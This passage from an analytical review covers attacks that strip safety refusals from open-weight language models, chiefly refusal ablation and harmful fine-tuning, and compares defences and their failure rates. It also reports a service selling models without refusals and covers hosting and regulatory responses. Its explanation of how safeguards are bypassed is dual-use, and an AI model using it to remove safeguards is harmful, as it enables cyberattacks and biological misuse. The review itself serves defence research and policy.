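error on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β × (error on harmful text)

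The first term preserves ordinary ability. The second scrambles the activations for harmful text throughout the network, so later layers can't easily recover what the text was about. The third makes harmful answers less likely.

On a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples raised a harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, and 10,000 examples raised it to between 0.72 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 after the same fine-tuning. RepNoise lowered scores on five general tests by at most 2 points. Additional ordinary safety training gave no protection.

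RepNoise depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first third of the network fixed while applying it, later fine-tuning raised the score to 0.73, whereas keeping the last third fixed made almost no difference. They also found that RepNoise fails against stronger fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings, and that switching to harmful questions from another source can break it.

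Such defences often prove weaker in outside tests than their developers report. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, cites the observation that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

### When the attacker does not fine-tune

TAR, SEAM and RepNoise all obstruct training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether such defences also hold against attacks that need no training. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and to small models from two other families, then attacked the models with two simple methods, one of them refusal ablation, on three standard sets of harmful requests. They used another language model to judge whether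 each answer was harmful, and measured ordinary ability with separate tests.

The defended models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10 percent of requests in nearly every test before tampering, and to between 16 and 96 percent afterwards. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it, which overstates how many requests a single version would answer. For SEAM, though, a small number of versions together answered almost as many requests as the full set.

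One explanation for the failure is that the defences leave the model's harmful knowledge in place. Defences against fine-tuning are designed for attackers who have to teach the model something harmful. If the model already knows the answer from pretraining and only a refusal holds it back, an attacker who can suppress the refusal avoids the obstacles to training.

TAR held up better than SEAM but reduced the model's general ability more. The 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 68.0 percent on MMLU without either defence, 63.0 percent with SEAM and 47.4 percent with TAR. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from general damage, since a weaker model gives fewer usable answers of any kind.

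Kuo and colleagues propose an addition called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea of rehearsal to refusal ablation. At each training step, ART ablates refusal in a temporary copy of the model and changes the original so that an ablated copy would be worse at producing harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the 8-billion-weight model answered after each kind of tampering.

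| Defence | After fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against the tampering method simulated during training, but by itself it did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR worked best overall, but the model still answered 43 percent of harmful requests after one kind of tampering and 67 percent after the other. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, ART also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 11 percent.

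The original papers on RepNoise and SEAM reported strong resistance to fine-tuning, but Kuo and colleagues found that the two methods barely reduced its success. They used a newer Llama model and trained SEAM on different data, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. The difference does suggest that the protection depends heavily on the details of the model and the training.

### How a defence changes the saving

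Knowing about the refusal direction saves an attacker almost no money on today's undefended models, but a defence that raises only the cost of fine-tuning increases the saving. The figures below are invented for illustration and include all the attacker's costs, including data.

| Invented case | Cost by fine-tuning | Cost using refusal ablation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $5 | $4 | $1 |
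| Defence against fine-tuning only | $20,000 | $4 | $19,996 |
| Defence against both | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Dangerous knowledge missing | $20,000 | $20,004 | none |

In the second case, the defence works, but the attacker still pays $4 because knowing the refusal direction lets them bypass it. The published finding, worth $1 before, is now worth almost $20,000. In the last case, refusal ablation still works, but the model doesn't have the information the attacker wants. The attacker has to buy the data and training anyway, so the $4 spent on ablation is wasted.

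No real defence has yet produced anything like the second case, since several hundred steps of fine-tuning are still cheap, but the results for TAR point in that direction. Without a defence, the model answered 22 percentage points more of the harmful requests after refusal ablation than after fine-tuning. With TAR, the difference was 33 points. Better defences could therefore make premises 3 and 4 true even if interpretability research found nothing new about refusal. A developer who tests a safeguard only against fine-tuning would miss the cheapest way to remove it.

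### Spreading refusal more widely

Several other defences target refusal ablation directly. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models refuse so uniformly. They wrote longer refusals for 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a statement declining the request, and the reason for declining. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples.

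After refusal ablation, the original models refused only 14 to 21 percent of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 91 to 97 percent. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablation then did more damage to the retrained models than to the originals. The retrained Llama 2 model, for instance, lost another 4.6 points and wrote coherent answers only 89 percent of the time. This suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities, so an attacker who tries to remove it gets a worse model.

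*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests why the wording of refusals should matter. In a model with 1 billion weights, the refusal direction lined up with the changes that training on the first words of refusals would make to the activations. If nearly all refusals open alike, these changes point in few directions, and a single edit can undo them. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions and made refusal ablation less effective, but according to the paper, variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

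Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, attack the problem from the other side, by making the refusal direction hard to find. They measure how far harmful and harmless requests lie apart along it:

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the separability is 4. INSEP trains the model to lower this number while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If the averages move to 2.1 and 1.9, the separability falls to 0.04, and someone looking for the direction finds little more than noise. The model must then base its refusals on some other structure.

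Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Their score multiplies resistance to harm by the quality of the model's behaviour and by the share of its exam performance that it keeps, so a defence that badly damages the model scores poorly. One older method reduced harmful answers on a small Llama model almost to zero, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests, and the method scored 0.087. On average, INSEP scored 0.80, ART 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model.

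*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes one of the defences that fell below the undefended average. The defence replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later weights to recognize them. Truong's own tests had already shown mixed results. Refusals rose by 2.2 points on a Llama model with little downside, and by 14.7 points on a Gemma model with a greater downside.

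INSEP's lead warrants some caution because the same team designed both the defence and the score. They did not test it against fine-tuning or against an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model. They say INSEP makes such attacks harder, but not that it rules them out.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

All these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model or try to suppress it after the model has learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept it out of the training data. They used a list of terms to flag pretraining documents on biology that could help someone cause harm, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered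 data and some on unfiltered data, using the same total amount of text for each.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that made them rate each possible answer separately. They resisted fine-tuning on related biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the defences that O'Brien and colleagues applied after pretraining withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the defences added after pretraining but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject, so filtering also protects against removing a safeguard by accident.

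Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusal because the attacker has to supply the knowledge. To stop a model from refusing, fine-tuning mostly has to change how its answers begin, since the model learned the rest in pretraining. A technical subject consists of many separate facts, and ten examples can't contain them. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning doesn't take much compute. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost little more than $100 at the hourly rate that Volkov's prices imply. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since collecting it takes money and expert help.

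Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn them later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on completely filtered data can contain no information about the excluded documents and still be either easy or hard to train on them. Safe texts can also teach skills that help with the dangerous task.

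Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore also trained the model to be worse at the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in, they removed the documents with the most medical content and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text they had to train each model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with DETER, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, the difference was only threefold.

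DETER hardly changed the error on general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at general exam questions and at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. This result looks much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' result, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, and so predict it better, long before it can answer hard questions. In a longer attack, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model.

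The advantage of filtering pretraining data over removing knowledge later may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases as well as whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, its best filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover medical knowledge as a model in which the researchers had suppressed that knowledge after pretraining. The gap widened with size, but nobody has shown that this trend continues up to the largest open models.

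Filtering pretraining data stops being protective once someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models used it well. Adding a defence that disrupts the processing of harmful text largely prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given such passages. They point out that people who can find these passages could also read them without a model. Filtering also works poorly against tendencies that take no specialized knowledge, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes. A developer also can't apply it to a finished model without repeating pretraining.

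*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a potentially more flexible alternative to filtering, in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and delete those weights before release. They can then keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the version without those weights. As in *LACUNA*, the developers choose where the knowledge is stored, so they don't have to find it afterwards.

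Premise 5 is therefore only partly right. Defenders do benefit from knowing about the refusal direction, since ART and INSEP depend on it, but so far the benefit is only partial protection, and none for models already released. Pretraining filters, the most durable defence against the misuse of knowledge, require no understanding of a model's internals and reduce what an attacker can gain from that understanding.

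## Publishing findings and releasing weights

With defences this limited, much depends on what interpretability researchers publish, which weights developers release, and which modified models hosting sites agree to carry.

### Methods, findings and tools

Some publications help an attacker much more than others. A general method, such as activation patching, can be applied to any behaviour and reveals nothing about safeguards until somebody uses it on them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, tests a circuit-tracing method on small language puzzles, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. The method also attaches short descriptions to the signals that pass between a model's parts, but in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model in the main tests, only 31 percent of the signals had a description that reliably fitted. An attacker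 would still have to apply the method to refusal, interpret the results and work out which weights to change.

A published finding about safeguards saves an attacker the work of discovering it, but its value to the attacker depends on how widely it holds. A map of the important weights in one model is little help with another model, and Li and colleagues found that such maps change with the questions used to make them. The refusal direction is far more useful, because Arditi and colleagues found one in each of the 13 models they studied. Anyone who read their paper could expect to find one in later models too.

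Tools and modified models widen access more directly than papers do. People can use a ready-made tool without understanding the finding behind it, and they can use a modified model without running the tool themselves. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, if 10,000 people want a model that never refuses, perhaps 20 could work from a research paper, 1,000 could run a tool, and all 10,000 could download a finished model.

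The paper might still be to blame for all 10,000 if nobody could have made the tool without it. But somebody could have written a tool that removed refusal with ordinary fine-tuning, so the paper probably improved the quality of the modified models more than it increased their number.

### The case for withholding and the case for openness

Barez and colleagues ask researchers to weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold some of them. They also oppose restrictions on interpretability research as a whole, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. These positions are compatible because withholding a single paper doesn't restrict the whole field. They leave researchers to judge how much harm justifies withholding an analysis, with some help from the five premises.

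On premises 1 and 2, a supporter of withholding can argue that finding where to intervene is the part of the work that takes skill, and that a paper spares attackers that part. This was a reasonable worry about the refusal direction before 2024. Now that the finding is public and other groups have built on it, withholding further descriptions would hinder an attacker very little. The worry is weaker still for findings about layers, because the freezing experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need them.

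The case for openness usually relies on premises 3 and 4. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* acknowledges in its impact statement that people might modify safety-relevant circuits, but argues that simpler weight edits and fine-tuning already account for most of this threat and that the new method "does not materially advance them". The low price of removing safeguards supports this argument, and Arditi and colleagues defended their own paper in a similar way.

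However, one of those simpler weight edits, refusal ablation, came out of interpretability research. Researchers can truthfully say that each new paper adds little to earlier work, even though the papers together make a large difference. Barez and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but Bengio and colleagues describe it for model releases, where small increases in risk can add up even if each looks acceptable. If ten findings each cut the remaining effort by 10 percent, an attacker needs only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the original effort.

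The argument that simpler attacks already exist also depends on fine-tuning remaining an easy way to remove safeguards, which better defences could change. The case for withholding a finding is therefore strongest when it reveals a new way to defeat a safeguard that is otherwise hard to bypass.

Even then, withholding findings carries risks. Kuo and colleagues showed that defences against fine-tuning often fail against refusal ablation. If they had not published this, a developer might have trusted such a defence and released a dangerous model that nobody could withdraw. Publishing findings also matters for premise 5, since defences such as ART and INSEP rely on the published refusal direction.

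Barez and colleagues point out a different problem with publishing findings about monitoring. If a developer watches certain internal features for signs of misuse and those features become public, attackers can try to write prompts that don't activate them. This matters most for closed models, because someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the monitor. Attackers also can't edit a closed model's weights, so the reply that simpler weight edits already exist doesn't apply. Secrecy may so protect a closed model's monitor better than it protects refusal in an open-weight model.

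Barez and colleagues also want researchers to work with developers on a fix before publishing detailed analyses of how a deployed model fails. Software companies rely on this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, because they can send a patch to their users. A patch can't reach weights an attacker has already downloaded, so for open-weight models, delaying publication helps most if the developer hasn't released the model yet. Two of Barez and colleagues' other suggestions don't depend on secrecy: developers can combine several independent safeguards of different kinds, and test the whole system against attackers who know exactly how it works.

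### Models without refusals as a product

Many people who want a model without safeguards no longer have to remove them themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the number of text-generation models on the site a year earlier at more than 200,000, so the tagged models probably make up about 3 percent or less. Tags are a crude measure because they miss models whose uploaders don't use them and don't show how many people run a model or for what purpose.

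Large models need expensive hardware to run, but users of a hosted service don't have to supply it. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that sells access to models it has changed so that they rarely refuse. At the end of August 2026, the start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. Wright reported in a follow-up article that the start-up added a cheaper model in October and advertised it to product owners and people who defend computer systems.

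The company finds and removes the mechanism behind refusals, and claims that this leaves the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. The side effects Fafuła measured are a reason to doubt such claims. A company spokesperson told Wright that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm. But Wright reports that when TechCrunch journalists tested the service, it agreed to write code for stealing passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

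A service like this weakens one of the limits on misuse of the largest open models, because customers share the cost of the hardware and need no skill. It also gives the seller a commercial reason to preserve as much capability as possible, and refusal ablation's main advantage over fine-tuning is that it preserves more.

Hosting also restores some of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. The company could watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded copy. But the company advertises that it doesn't keep customers' inputs or outputs, which would make misuse hard to investigate afterwards.

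Wright reports that in early September 2026 no US federal policy required developers to build specific safeguards into their models, and that a voluntary scheme for government checks before release exempted open-source models. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

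### Where a hosting site draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may do all of these things on request, even if its maker built it for another purpose. Hugging Face therefore has to infer the maker's purpose to apply the policy.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its name as a model for offensive cyber operations. It left up the uploader's other models, including a second version of GLM-5.3 without that label. The uploader says this version refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, though users must accept certain conditions to download it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and kept others.

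If a hosting site decides whether to remove a model based on the uploader's description, the uploader may be able to keep it online by changing the description. The site could instead test whether a modified model refuses much less often than the original, which would catch mislabelled models. But Guo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can badly weaken refusal by accident, so the test would also flag many accurately labelled models. It couldn't show on its own whether an uploader removed the safeguards on purpose.

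Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering models without safeguards to everyone is a different matter. His distinction matches the one between a finding and a finished product, and it suggests that a hosting site's choices may affect casual misuse more than a researcher's decision to publish.

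Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. The developer of one removal tool says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. Hugging Face itself encountered excessive refusal when it came under attack in 2026. A commercial model refused to help, so the company turned to the open-weight model GLM 5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports. The episode is a good argument for open weights and for safeguards that can recognize a defender, but a weaker one for distributing models that refuse nobody.

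Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who led the refusal-direction paper, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between full developer control and almost no restrictions, so that users could customize a model without removing every safeguard. The start-up's remaining limits show that partial removal is possible, but when a model's weights are open, later users can remove those limits too.

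### Testing a model as if it had no safeguards

Developers usually test the version of a model they intend to release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that for open-weight models this is the wrong thing to test. Other people will fine-tune the model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the results. Nobody has to test these modified versions before using them, and each round of changes can move the model further from the version that passed.

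In the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with almost none of the dangerous biology requests before refusal ablation and with 98 percent of them afterwards. A developer who tested only the original version would wrongly conclude that the model was safe to release.

Bengio and colleagues hold that developers should not release open-weight models without extra tests that account for the removal of safeguards. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned them as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such a test is useful because it shows whether the model would be acceptable without safeguards. Assuming that safeguards will be removed is safer if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them. If the model would not be acceptable, the developer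 can keep the weights private or leave the dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

A test of a model's safeguards before release is only as good as the attack it uses. Neither fine-tuning nor refusal ablation worked well on every model that Dombrowski and colleagues tried, so a developer should test both. Publishing findings about removal can also help testers, who may otherwise use weaker methods than an attacker will. Even a thorough test can't include methods that researchers discover after the release.

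Testing a model after its weights are released can warn of risks but can't undo the release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, ran on the published GLM-5.3 model. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious users, though it could also help defenders.

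Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts and, in separate tests with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. Its safeguards had held at most 36 percent of the time against simple techniques, so a new finding about how the model refuses could have made it only a little easier to misuse, and the decision to release such a capable model mattered far more.

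### Staged access

A developer can release a model in stages rather than either keep it private or publish its weights right away. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release and offering the model to progressively larger groups. Both options give people time to find problems while the developer can still change course, until the weights become public or somebody in an earlier group leaks them.

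Toh and Jain propose three tiers for access, which regulators or a standards body would administer:

- *AI for Learning* covers models with deliberately limited abilities, and their weights can be open.
- *AI for Exploration* serves research and development, and the checks on users become stricter as capability rises.
- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* is open only to vetted organizations, which can't download the weights freely.

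They rate each model on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its intended field, and its use and safety record. They then assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. A model rated Exploration on capability but Frontier on autonomy would count as Frontier.

The safety record includes whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can remove them, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. On present evidence, nearly every middle-tier model that depends on refusal would fail this test. The proposal would then restrict many models that are open today, unless their developers could show that the models lack dangerous abilities.

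Whether the danger justifies such restrictions is disputed. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to restrict open weights but recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but they note that in July 2025 there was no common standard for release, so one company could freely publish a model of a kind that another considered too dangerous. If a developer staged its release, users could turn to a competitor's model while they waited. Licence terms are a weak substitute because a developer may be unable to prevent the uses it prohibits.

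### Rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Toh and Jain). A voluntary code accompanying the Act advises developers to put safeguards in place before release and to document the risks for others who build on their models, because open weights are difficult to monitor afterwards (Özcan and colleagues).

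Training compute is a rough guide to what a new model can do, but it is a poor guide to what a small modification can change. Volkov removed the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model in 45 minutes, at a price that would rent about one GPU. If that GPU ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is generous, the job took

45 × 60 × 10¹⁵ = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

The 10²⁵ threshold is about 3.7 million times higher than the compute used for this modification. Even a threshold for modifications set at a thousandth of that level would be about 3,700 times too high to cover it. A rule that counted only training compute would not cover refusal ablation at any threshold, because refusal ablation involves no training.

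A regulator could lower the threshold to cover small fine-tuning runs, but the rule would then also cover thousands of harmless adaptations, such as a model that a clinic has tuned to summarize its notes. The regulator could instead look at the outcome, for example whether a capable model has lost most of its refusals, but somebody would then have to test a great many models and decide who answers for the results. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains unclear who should be accountable when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The candidates include the original developer, the person who made the change and the site that hosts the modified copy. If the model is sold as a hosted service, the seller is another candidate, and one whom a regulator can at least identify.
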